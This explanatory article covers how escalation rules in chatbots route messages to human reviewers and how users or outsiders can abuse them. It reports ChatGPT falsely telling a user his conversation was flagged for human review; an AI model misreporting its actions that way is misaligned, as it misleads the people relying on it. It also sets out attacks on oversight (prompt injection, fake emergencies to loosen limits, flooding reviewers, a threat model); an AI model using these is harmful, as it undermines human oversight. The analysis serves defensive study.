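# How emergency-phrase escalation rules in AI systems can be abused

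## What is an escalation rule, and what happens when one fires?

An escalation rule makes an AI system send a case to a human or an outside body, or switch to a stricter or looser mode, when a set condition is met. The trigger is what makes the rule fire, such as a word, a phrase, a numerical score or the value of a field in a form. Developers build these rules into customer-service bots, health chatbots and general assistants like ChatGPT because all of them eventually receive messages that software should not handle alone, such as those from a patient with chest pain or a student who writes about suicide.

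These rules can be abused because, in most products, the user writes the text they act on. A user who knows or guesses the trigger phrase can set off the rule without an emergency. Some users may only want to reach a human, while others may want to wear out the staff who check the alerts, send police to someone else's home, or get a model to drop its usual limits. Operators of hospital alarms, burglar alarms and emergency phone lines faced similar problems long before chatbots existed.

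### From message to reviewer

An escalation usually passes through an input, a detector, a queue, a reviewer and a consequence. Companies rarely publish enough to show how all five work. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) did in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health*, their paper on Crisis Message Detector-1, which they built for an American online mental-health provider with more than 200,000 patients.

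The input is a chat message from a patient to a clinician. The detector compares the message with a list of crisis terms and, if one matches, calculates the probability that the message describes a crisis. The queue is a channel in Slack, a workplace messaging program, where the software posts any message whose probability is above a threshold. Each post includes the patient's words, the time they were sent and a link to the medical record. The reviewer, who reads each escalated case and decides what happens next, is a crisis specialist. The specialist also labels each post as appropriately or inappropriately flagged. The consequence is whatever the specialist then does for the patient.

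In October 2022 the system processed 102,471 messages. The median time from a patient's message to a specialist's triage was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day, compared with an average of over nine hours before the system existed. Specialists took about a minute or less once a post appeared. That speed is probably due partly to a light load, since the published rates imply fewer than thirty posts a day.

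Such a system can make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. A false alarm is an escalation of a case that was not an emergency, whether by mistake or by design. A miss is a real emergency that the system never escalated, or that a reviewer received and wrongly dismissed. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of a miss, in which an alert that should have gone to a parent was not sent. Making a detector fire more readily tends to reduce misses but increase false alarms. Because real emergencies are rare, even a good detector can produce a queue made up mostly of false alarms.

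The parts vary from product to product. Input can come from sources other than the user, such as a support ticket or a web page, and an outsider can plant text there for the model to obey, which is called prompt injection. Queues also differ, and one of the more consequential settings is what happens when nobody answers. In *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, Dawn P documents the options for Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent. A business can have Fin hold its answer until an employee has checked it, give the request a priority from low to urgent, and set a time limit. When the limit expires, Fin can wait indefinitely, hand the conversation to somebody else, or send its draft and carry on. If Fin is set to send its draft, unchecked answers go out when the queue is overloaded.

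A chatbot's statement that it has escalated something is not evidence that it has. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whose delusions about saving the world ChatGPT had encouraged for weeks. When Brooks asked to report this, ChatGPT told him that his distress had automatically set off a critical flag and that the conversation was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither start a human review nor see whether automatic flags existed. The escalation system was separate from the chat model, which had made up its account of what the system was doing.

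### Phrase rules in current products

Rules that act on particular phrases are still common, mostly for commercial purposes. James, in *Escalation rules and human hand-off*, a help page for the booking software Momence, defines escalation rules as "phrases or scenarios" that mark a conversation as needing a human, and advises businesses to check the volume of escalations weekly at first. The examples are routine requests, such as a customer asking about a corporate rate. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, released a new phrase feature in June 2026. *Amazon Connect Customer launches real-time dashboard alerts from conversational analytics* (AWS, 2026) describes alerts that reach a call-centre supervisor while the customer is still talking, for instance when the customer threatens to cancel an account.

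Health products use phrase lists to detect medical emergencies. Loop Health's *Emergency Handling* describes how Luna, a health chatbot, scans each message for emergency terms before the AI model runs. If a message matches the more serious list, Luna gives a fixed instruction to call an ambulance without waiting for the model. If it matches a second list of worrying but less definite symptoms, the software checks the patient's record for known risks. When a user takes back an emergency and says they were joking, Luna tries to judge whether the retraction is genuine. Luna checks the lists first for speed, which is a good reason when someone may be having a heart attack.

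Some suppliers let customers adjust how sensitive the detector is. Ocelot's *Concerning Interactions* describes a slider for its virtual assistant. At more sensitive settings, the detector flags more conversations as concerning but, according to the page, may also produce more false positives. When it flags one, chosen staff members get an email, an on-screen notice or the sound of a car alarm. The detector uses a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, instead of a keyword list. It judges each interaction without the rest of the conversation, which is a real weakness when so much depends on context.

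Suppliers have also learned that loosely written rules fire too often. Klaviyo's *How to configure escalation rules*, a guide for online shops, recommends describing a situation in plain language rather than listing words, and warns against triggers as broad as "anything urgent". Dawn P's guide gives similar advice, although one of its sample instructions has Fin escalate immediately if a customer uses certain words that express annoyance. All of this guidance is about limiting accidental escalations, and none of it covers customers who set off a rule deliberately.

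### Four kinds of detector

Consider the sentence "this meeting is killing me", typed by a bored employee. What happens to it depends on the detector.

A keyword rule fires only when a sentence contains a fixed string on its list, such as "killing me". The call-centre rules that AWS documents include an exact match and a slightly more flexible pattern match, which can specify the distance between words. Neither kind of match takes account of what the sentence means.

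A statistical classifier gives the text a score. Its developers collect examples, often thousands, label each as safe or unsafe, and let a program work out which features go with which label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier like this is never given the written policy behind the labels and has to infer it from the examples. The system then compares the score with a threshold. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes this step for filters on a model's output: the filter lets text through if its risk score S is no higher than the threshold τ, and blocks it otherwise. An escalation rule sends an alert instead of blocking the text. Suppose the bored employee's sentence scores 0.03, because "killing" raises the score and "meeting" lowers it. That score would trigger an alert at a threshold of 0.01, which Swaminathan and colleagues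 used, but not at 0.5.

A reasoning model reads the message and a policy written in ordinary language, then works through how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. The policy's wording affects how readily the model raises an alarm, as the threshold does in a classifier. Under a policy that covers threats and exempts figures of speech, the model should recognise the idiom in the complaint about the meeting and not flag it. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) prints the instructions for one such detector, which require it to treat any ambiguous text as suicidal. Under those instructions, the same complaint could well raise an alarm.

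Reasoning models are also slow, expensive and fallible. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives OpenAI's two open reasoning detectors F1 scores between 79.3% and 82.9% on two public sets of moderation examples. (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect detector scores 100%.) OpenAI added that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than these models.

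Mixed systems run a fast detector first and a more careful one second. For self-harm and biology, OpenAI described using small, fast classifiers, tuned to miss little, to pick out relevant content, which an internal reasoning model called Safety Reasoner then judges. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power, which helps explain why the company doesn't run it on everything. In such a system, the first stage would probably flag "this meeting is killing me" and the second would discard it before it reached a reviewer.

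The crisis detector of Swaminathan and colleagues is an older kind of mixed system, in which a keyword list selects messages for a classifier to check. The list alone would have been nearly useless as an alarm, because under 6% of the messages it caught were real crises. After the classifier had filtered them, 66% were. The list is also the weak point of the design. Four of the 17 crises that the system missed never reached the classifier, because the patients had used phrases that weren't on the list.

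### Why the user's own words can still set it off

Large providers no longer rely on keywords alone. OpenAI uses classifiers and reasoning models alongside blocklists, and AWS's *Create Contact Lens rules using the Connect Customer admin website* describes generative AI matching as well as the older exact matching. These methods remove many of the most obvious false alarms, but it is less clear how well they prevent false alarms that someone triggers on purpose.

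Recent tests of guardrails, the filters that block unsafe text, give some idea of how much single words still affect a detector. Guardrails use the same detection step as escalation rules. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) used the XSTest benchmark, which includes harmless questions such as how not to "bomb" a test at school. The paper's reasoning-based guard wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three suspicious-looking words. The Granite detector flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard also flagged more prompts as the number of such words increased, but stayed below 4%. ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged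 none.

Those zeros are encouraging, but every prompt in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would also score zero. And the tests measure misreading, where a detector takes an innocent message for something else. In a deliberate false alarm, the writer states an emergency in plain words and the detector interprets them correctly. If a classifier's only input is the message, it must give a true report and a false one in identical words the same score, so any detector that flags the first will also flag the second. Better language models do not change this, but other information might, such as the account's history, and human reviewers are there partly to consider it.

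### OpenAI's review process

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, is the fullest recent description of such a process from a large AI company. The process it describes begins with automated systems that analyse what users write and how they behave. These systems use classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful material.

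When the software flags an account or a conversation, trained staff review the exchange itself, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They work under confidentiality rules and have limited access to the user's information. OpenAI says it includes this step because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing "intent or nuance". Reviewers can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a breach of the rules, or pass it on for closer examination. If the breach is serious, OpenAI closes the user's account, looks for the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

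Staff investigate further the small share of cases with signs of serious real-world harm, and rate the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. The criteria are deliberately flexible, because a person planning violence may never type out the target, the means and the time. This makes sense for catching real attackers, but a message can also qualify without the details that would make it easy to check.

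The passage from OpenAI's August 2025 account that Al-Sibai quoted in the magazine Futurism was shorter. It mentioned specialised pipelines, a small review team and that the company "may refer" imminent threats to police, but not a separate investigation. The April 2026 version adds more judgement between the flag and the police. It doesn't give figures on how many flags reviewers receive or dismiss, which outsiders would most need to tell whether that judgement is careful or hurried. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. OpenAI plans to eventually automate detection fully and send only serious misuse and critical risks to a small, vetted team.

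### What an escalation can lead to

When an escalation rule fires, the most common consequence is human review. This takes a reviewer's time and exposes a private conversation to a stranger, even when the reviewer dismisses the case within a minute.

A referral is a report from an AI company to police or another outside body about a user or a threat. Referrals are far rarer than reviews, but OpenAI made more than 200 to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). The company no longer controls what happens once the police have a report.

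An escalation can also change what the model may do, sometimes with no human involved. Klaviyo's shopping assistant stops composing a reply as soon as a rule matches. Constantin reported that OpenAI announced at the end of October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that several such endings might lead to the whole account being paused. OpenAI also estimates users' ages from their behaviour and moves those who seem to be under 18 into a more restricted version, which adults moved by mistake can leave only by proving their age. These changes all tighten the limits, but a rule could also loosen them. For example, a developer might want the model to give fuller medical detail to a person who reports an overdose. A user could then falsely claim an emergency to get information that the model would otherwise withhold.

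## Why are most emergency flags false even when nobody is attacking?

Even when nobody is abusing the system, most emergency flags are false because a detector scans so many harmless conversations that even a tiny error rate produces more false flags than there are emergencies.

### Calculating precision

Precision, the share of escalated cases that are real emergencies, depends on three numbers. The base rate, b, is the share of all cases that are real emergencies. The detection rate, d, is the share of real emergencies that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

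Among N conversations there are bN emergencies, and the detector flags dbN of them. The remaining (1 − b)N conversations are harmless, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, and N cancels out:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Suppose 1,000,000 conversations include 100 real emergencies, a base rate of 0.01%. A detector catches 95% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It produces 95 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so its precision is 95 out of 10,094, or about 0.9%. Reviewers would have to open more than a hundred flagged conversations, on average, to find one emergency.

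| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Even when the detector wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 10,000, about half of its alarms are false. Even if the detector with the 1% error rate caught all 100 emergencies, only about 1% of its flags would be real. Reviewing 10,094 flags would take 168 hours at a minute per case, which is roughly the time crisis specialists needed in the study by Swaminathan and colleagues.

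*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the formula to the same problem in computer security, where software searches activity logs for break-ins. The paper's example is a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Even if the software caught every break-in and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would then stop caring about them.

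The fallacy in Axelsson's title is ignoring the base rate, which is how common something is. He illustrated it with a 99% accurate test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson assumed his network figures rather than measuring them, but the same formula applies whether software processes log records or chatbot conversations.

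Error rates from published guardrail tests can't be put directly into the formula. The reasoning-based guard that wrongly flagged 4% of harmless XSTest prompts was tested on questions that researchers had chosen because they look dangerous, so its error rate on ordinary conversations is probably much lower. Precision also depends on who is writing. The system built by Swaminathan and colleagues reached 66% precision partly because its users were already mental-health patients, who have crises much more often than the general public.

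A second detector can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the 10,094 flagged conversations go to another detector that also catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases. About 90 true flags and 100 false ones would remain, raising precision from 0.9% to 47%, but five more emergencies would be missed. If both detectors misclassify the same sentences, as they probably would with a false emergency written in plain words, the gain is much smaller.

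### How sure should an operator be before escalating?

Since a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more misses, the best one depends on how much each kind of error costs.

Let p be the probability that a particular case is an emergency, c the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a miss. If the operator escalates the case, there is a 1 − p chance that the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c. If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is pL. Escalating is cheaper when

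(1 − p)c < pL

Adding pc to both sides gives c < p(c + L), and dividing by c + L gives the rule: escalate when

p > c / (c + L)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating is a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of a real emergency. An operator following this rule should escalate even a case that is 97% likely to be harmless. A system with low precision may therefore be working as intended, because its operator takes misses seriously.

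The rule can also show when a detector is too poor to be worth using. Suppose a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and reviewers can't tell a detector's stronger flags from its weaker ones. The operator would then do better to ignore the detector with a 1% false-positive rate, because it raises 9,999 false alarms and the 95 emergencies it catches make up for only 4,750 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be only about 1,000 false alarms, and the detector would be well worth having. Anyone who compares a death with a minute of a reviewer's time will choose a ratio far above 50 to 1, and above about 105 to 1 even the worse detector is worth using. The 1% threshold that Swaminathan and colleagues used implies a ratio of 99 to 1, if their classifier's scores were accurate probabilities.

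The harm from a false alarm depends on what the escalation leads to. A needless review may take a minute, but a needless police visit can frighten or injure someone. If missing a real emergency were only ten times as bad as a mistaken police visit, calling the police would be justified when the probability of a real emergency was above 1/11, or about 9%. So it makes sense for a company to require much stronger evidence to call the police than to send a case to its own reviewers.

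The rule treats every case separately, but in practice c rises as the queue grows, because each extra alarm delays the others and tired reviewers make more mistakes. It also treats p as fixed, although people who know the trigger can change how often a flagged message is genuine.

### School monitoring software

Companies that sell monitoring software seldom publish their false-alarm rates, but some school districts keep their own records. The district in Lawrence, Kansas, uses Gaggle, a program that scans what students write and store on school accounts for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports the Associated Press's analysis of data it obtained through a public records request. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including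 over 200 from homework.

Gaggle mistakenly flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Staff called members of a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures, and the students had to produce backup copies to show there was none. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

A little over a third of the alerts were therefore about something that officials thought mattered. That is far better than 0.9%, but the precision for emergencies is probably a good deal lower, because a problem can deserve a teacher's attention without being an emergency. The data don't include how many documents Gaggle scanned or how many real emergencies it missed, so nobody can calculate its false-positive rate or detection rate from them.

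Polk County in Florida, a school district with more than 100,000 students, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. These figures are also hard to interpret, because a hospitalisation shows that somebody judged the danger to be serious but not whether they were right. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic.

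A case from Tennessee shows how large c can become. A 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing people in an online chat with classmates, and Gaggle flagged it. Officers arrested her before the morning was over. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves reviewers little room to decide that a child was joking. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had not used the product as intended, and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

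School officials in Lawrence say that the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those were real, the threshold rule could justify several hundred false alarms if each led to no more than a conversation with a counsellor, but not if each led to an arrest. Chatbot monitoring is fairly similar, since in both cases software scans the writing of a large and mostly harmless population. But a school can call a student in to ask what a sentence meant, which a company with hundreds of millions of users usually can't do.

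### Crisis Text Line's word list

A crisis line faces a different version of the problem, because everyone who writes to it wants help and the operator has to decide whom to answer first. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* describes how the American text-message service handled this after its launch in 2013. Relying mostly on instinct, staff listed 50 words they expected people at high risk to use. If a program found one of those words in a person's opening messages, it highlighted the conversation in orange and moved it to the top of the queue.

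The list caused both false alarms and missed emergencies. A person who wrote that they were depressed but not suicidal went to the top because the program recognised "suicidal" but not the "not" before it. Someone who wrote that they were walking towards a bridge was not moved up, because nothing in the sentence was on the list.

Crisis Text Line replaced the list with a statistical model that learned from past conversations. After each conversation, counsellors recorded whether the person had been at high risk. The model used a measure called pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a phrase and an outcome occur together with how often they would by chance. A phrase that turned up unusually often in high-risk conversations counted towards a flag, whether or not it was on the list. In a test on more than 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52% fewer false alarms than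 the word list and had a 13% lower miss rate.

Reducing both errors at once is valuable, because moving a threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. But in the example of a million conversations and a 1% false-positive rate, the same improvements would raise precision only from 0.9% to just under 2%. Crisis Text Line also reported an accuracy of 90.2%, which means little without the base rate. In the same example, a detector that never flagged anybody would classify 99.99% of conversations correctly.

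When this service raised a false alarm, the person reached a counsellor sooner than they needed to and others waited longer, but nobody was sent to the person's home. That makes a low threshold easier to defend there than in a system that can refer people to the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The strongest evidence against AI companies escalating less in response to these false alarms comes from Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where an attacker killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier, as Global News reported, but did not tell the police about it until after the shooting.

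O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers banned the user but found no "credible and imminent planning", which the company required before it would make a referral. The attacker had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name.

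Others have described more disagreement inside the company. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, wrote that OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated whether to contact the police before leadership decided against it. In a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026, British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that managers refused, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested that claim, and the conversations remain secret.

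The decision looks like a terrible miss in hindsight, but whether it was unreasonable in June 2025 depends on how many equally alarming accounts belonged to people who never hurt anybody. If there were ten, the threshold rule would favour referring all of them under almost any weighting of a missed threat against a false referral. If there were 100,000, referring them all would have sent police to a very large number of harmless people. OpenAI defended its caution partly on these grounds, warning that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy (MobileSyrup, 2026).

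OpenAI has since lowered the threshold, although by O'Leary's account the change began before the shooting. She wrote that the company had adopted its more flexible referral criteria "several months ago" and would refer the same account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems. In March, Solomon announced that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to further steps. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026) mentions talks about involving Canadian privacy, mental-health and police experts.

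The published wording has also changed. After the shooting, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quoted the standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In its April 2026 policy, OpenAI wrote only of "harm to others". This may be a lower threshold or a shorter statement of the same one.

OpenAI reported 200 or more police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no earlier figure for comparison, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges, so outsiders can't calculate the precision of the referrals. It did link to news reports of two cases. In one, Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed information to the FBI about his alleged plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies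 his guilt and objects that investigators received the man's questions without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing error rates.

Canadian politicians have pushed for legal duties as well. Within weeks of the shooting, the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would regulate if OpenAI did not change. Law professor Emily Laidlaw, quoted in the Lethbridge Herald (2026), thought a legal standard for reporting would probably not "differ very much" from the policy OpenAI already had. She wanted a narrow law that protected users' privacy but still required companies to report serious concerns. Geist argued for more transparency instead of more reporting to the police.

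On 10 June the Government of Canada (2026) introduced a bill covering social media and AI chatbots. It would impose a duty to act responsibly, require companies to submit safety plans, and create a new commission to oversee them, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged the federal government to go further and change the Criminal Code, as reported in The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and OpenAI is contesting the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

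Lawsuits like British Columbia's make a missed threat more expensive for the company, while a mistaken referral mostly burdens the user and the police. A company that considered only its own interests would therefore set a lower threshold for referral than one that considered everyone's, and the pressure since Tumbler Ridge has mostly been to lower it.

### Why a low threshold makes a deliberate false alarm cheap

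A lower threshold catches more people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but it also makes an emergency easier to fake. Bayes' theorem, the source of the precision formula, shows how much easier. After someone reads a message, the odds that the case is real equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely that message is in a real emergency than in a harmless conversation.

If 100 in a million conversations involve a real emergency, the odds that any given one does are 1 to 9,999. To reach a threshold of about 2%, or odds of 1 to 50, a message has to be about 200 times more likely in a real emergency than otherwise. To reach a threshold of 50%, it has to be about 10,000 times more likely. A plain statement that something terrible is about to happen might well meet the lower threshold, since few people write such things idly. To meet the higher one, someone faking an emergency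 might have to invent a consistent story with names, places and times, and a reviewer could check some of those details.

A fake emergency message takes seconds to type, but a reviewer needs a minute or more to check it. Some cities fine the owners of burglar alarms that repeatedly go off for no reason, but chatbot users normally pay nothing for false flags. Fakes are also hard to notice among the honest mistakes. If the detector already produces 9,999 false flags, a hundred deliberate ones increase the total by only 1%.

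Enough fakes can also make the rule miss real emergencies. Suppose that 100 messages a month contain a certain kind of plea and that five of them are real, a rate of 5%, which is above a 2% threshold. If people send another 160 fake pleas in the same words, only five of the 260 messages are real, or 1.9%. An operator who kept following the rule would stop escalating that plea and miss all five emergencies.

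## Who gains from a false alarm, and can words alone force a human review?

Whether people send fake pleas depends on what they could gain. If an escalation rule must fire on a certain kind of message, anyone who can type that message can force a human review. The reviewer mostly decides what happens next, but some senders want only the review itself.

### Who would raise a false alarm

| Who | What they want | What they control | What a false alarm costs them |
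|---|---|---|---|
| A user who wants a human | A person to talk to, or a faster answer | Their own messages | Seconds of typing, and perhaps less trust next time |
| A harasser | Trouble for somebody else, such as a police visit | Their own messages, including what they claim about the victim | An account they can replace, and some risk of prosecution |
| Someone hiding another act | Reviewers who are too busy to notice it | How many alarms they raise, and when | The work of raising many alarms, any of which could draw attention to them |
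| An outsider whose text reaches the model | An alarm or a changed answer in another person's conversation | A web page, email or ticket that the model will read | Very little, since they may have no account to lose |

Users who want to reach a human are probably the most common group that gains from a false alarm, and the least malicious. A shopper who has given up on a bot may get a person faster with an alarming message than with a polite request. This wastes a few minutes of an employee's time at a business, but on a crisis line a false alarm could delay help for someone in danger.

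Careful review is a good defence against harassers, who need the reviewer to believe their story. The worst outcome is swatting, in which a false report sends armed police to the victim, and a reviewer who recognises that the report is false can prevent it. Careful review does much less to stop users who want to reach a human, because they have already reached one by the time anyone judges the claim. It also does little against flooding attacks, which aim to use up reviewers' time.

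Account penalties mainly deter people who expect to keep using the account, such as long-standing customers. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT account, but the attacker opened a second one. Criminal law can deter some people whom account penalties don't. Darren Farmer of the London Ambulance Service, quoted by Cambs News, warned that hoax emergency calls are a crime in Britain and can lead to a fine or prison. It is less clear that telling a chatbot the same lie would break that law.

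Outsiders are even harder to punish, because the operator may well blame the user when an outsider's prompt injection sets off an alarm in that user's conversation. An AI agent, a model that takes actions on its own, could also raise false alarms by mistake or because someone told it to.

### A threat model of human oversight

A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker could do to a system. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) presents one for the human supervision of AI systems. Most of the team work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the national cybersecurity agency. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the team argue that this safeguard also gives attackers a new target. One of their examples is a mental-health chatbot whose staff watch for conversations about suicide.

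They treat oversight as if it were software and trace how data moves through it. Users send inputs to the AI system and receive its outputs. The system sends information about its operation to the oversight staff, who can correct the system or shut it down. The staff use separate software to help them interpret what they receive. They report to managers, who give them instructions, and they follow guidelines from an external advisory board. Users can also send reports to the staff without going through the AI system.

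Data crosses a privilege boundary when it passes between parties with different rights. Ditz and colleagues draw five of these boundaries. One is between users and the AI system, and another is between users and the oversight staff. The other three separate the staff from the AI system, their managers and the advisory board.

Users normally have no say over what the staff work on. An escalation rule gives them some influence, because a message containing the right words goes into the reviewers' queue. A false alarm takes the same route as a real one, so security software has no break-in to detect.

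To find possible attacks, the team used STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft named after the initials of its six categories.

| Category | What the attacker does | Example for human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Acts under a false identity | Stealing a reviewer's login with a fake email |
| Tampering | Changes data or the way a system behaves | Sending prompt injections to the AI system |
| Repudiation | Does something forbidden that the system can't trace | Bribing a reviewer, who then edits the logs |
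| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | Intercepting what the AI system sends to reviewers |
| Denial of service | Makes a system unavailable | Overloading the reviewers' network with traffic |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights they should not have | Manipulating the AI system until it can override reviewers |

A false emergency doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The user has logged in under their own name, altered no stored data and done nothing the software forbids. Denial of service is the closest match, but Ditz and colleagues apply it only to networks and software. Their examples are overloading a network, exploiting a bug to shut down the oversight software, and cutting off staff who work away from the AI system. Their summary lists the AI system and the oversight software as the parts at risk, but not the staff. Their longer example, about an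 eye clinic, includes attacks on the clinic's computers but none on the doctors' attention.

The recommended defences have the same limit. Monitoring network traffic, separating humans from bots and restricting what either can do could stop a program that sends a million requests, but one person typing a believable false emergency would look like an ordinary user.

The paper does contain the ideas needed to fill this gap. It takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: staff must understand the system and what their interventions will do (epistemic access), be able to change how the system behaves (causal power), be in charge of their own actions (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). Ditz and colleagues mention that fatigue can impair self-control and that poor working conditions can erode attention, but they don't connect either problem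 to an attacker. They list only epistemic access and causal power as at risk from denial of service.

Someone who raised enough false alarms to exhaust the staff would be attacking their self-control, possibly through the direct reporting channel the team had already drawn. The team calls its list a starting point, and reviewers' attention seems an obvious addition.

### When a free claim is still worth believing

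Economists use the term cheap talk for a message that takes no money or effort to send, doesn't commit the sender to anything and can't be checked when it arrives. A typed claim of an emergency comes close to this. Cheap talk can still be informative if the sender and the receiver want the same thing. For example, a person whose kitchen is on fire and the fire brigade both want a fire engine to come, while most people without a fire don't want one.

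How much to believe a claim therefore depends partly on what people gain by making it. Few people with a safe home want to spend the night on a psychiatric ward, so most people who ask to do so probably need it. But almost any frustrated customer would like to talk to an employee who can approve a refund. If a certain phrase reliably gets customers through to that employee, they will learn to use it, and after a while it will be of little use for identifying urgent problems.

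A record of earlier claims can also discourage people from lying. Staff may remember the last false claim from someone who contacts the same service every week. This works less well if the person can open a new account.

The threshold rule for escalation gives an idea of how much lying a system can tolerate. Suppose that everyone with a real emergency says so, and that a share q of everyone else falsely claims one. If b is the base rate, the share of claims that are real is

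b / (b + (1 − b)q)

The operator should go on escalating these claims while that share is above c / (c + L), where c is the cost of a false alarm and L is the cost of a miss. Rearranging gives

q < (L / c) × b / (1 − b)

If missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% of the people using a crisis service have a real emergency, about half of the others would have to lie about having one before the operator should stop reviewing such claims. If only a tenth of them lied, 1,000 people would produce ten real claims and 99 false ones, and all 109 would still be worth reviewing.

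On the general chatbot with 100 emergencies in a million conversations, the claim alone would not be worth escalating if one in every 200 other users lied. A specialised service can therefore escalate on the claim alone in cases where a general chatbot often can't. The formula leaves out the reviewers' workload, so the real limits are probably lower.

In the usual theory of cheap talk, a receiver who hears too many lies stops listening, so lying becomes pointless. An operator whose escalation rule must fire cannot stop responding. Some emergency dispatchers work under this kind of rule. Those interviewed for *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* all regarded their protocol as mandatory, and many applied it to the letter, so they sent ambulances to people who, in their professional judgement, did not need one. Following the protocol also protected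 them if somebody complained.

Most AI products that route cases to staff have a weaker rule. A false emergency claim still forces a review, but the reviewer can ignore the claim when deciding what to do.

### Patients who say they are suicidal to get into hospital

Psychiatric emergency departments are a good place to study both questions, because staff can hardly refuse to assess someone who says they are suicidal, and a hospital bed is valuable to a person with nowhere to sleep.

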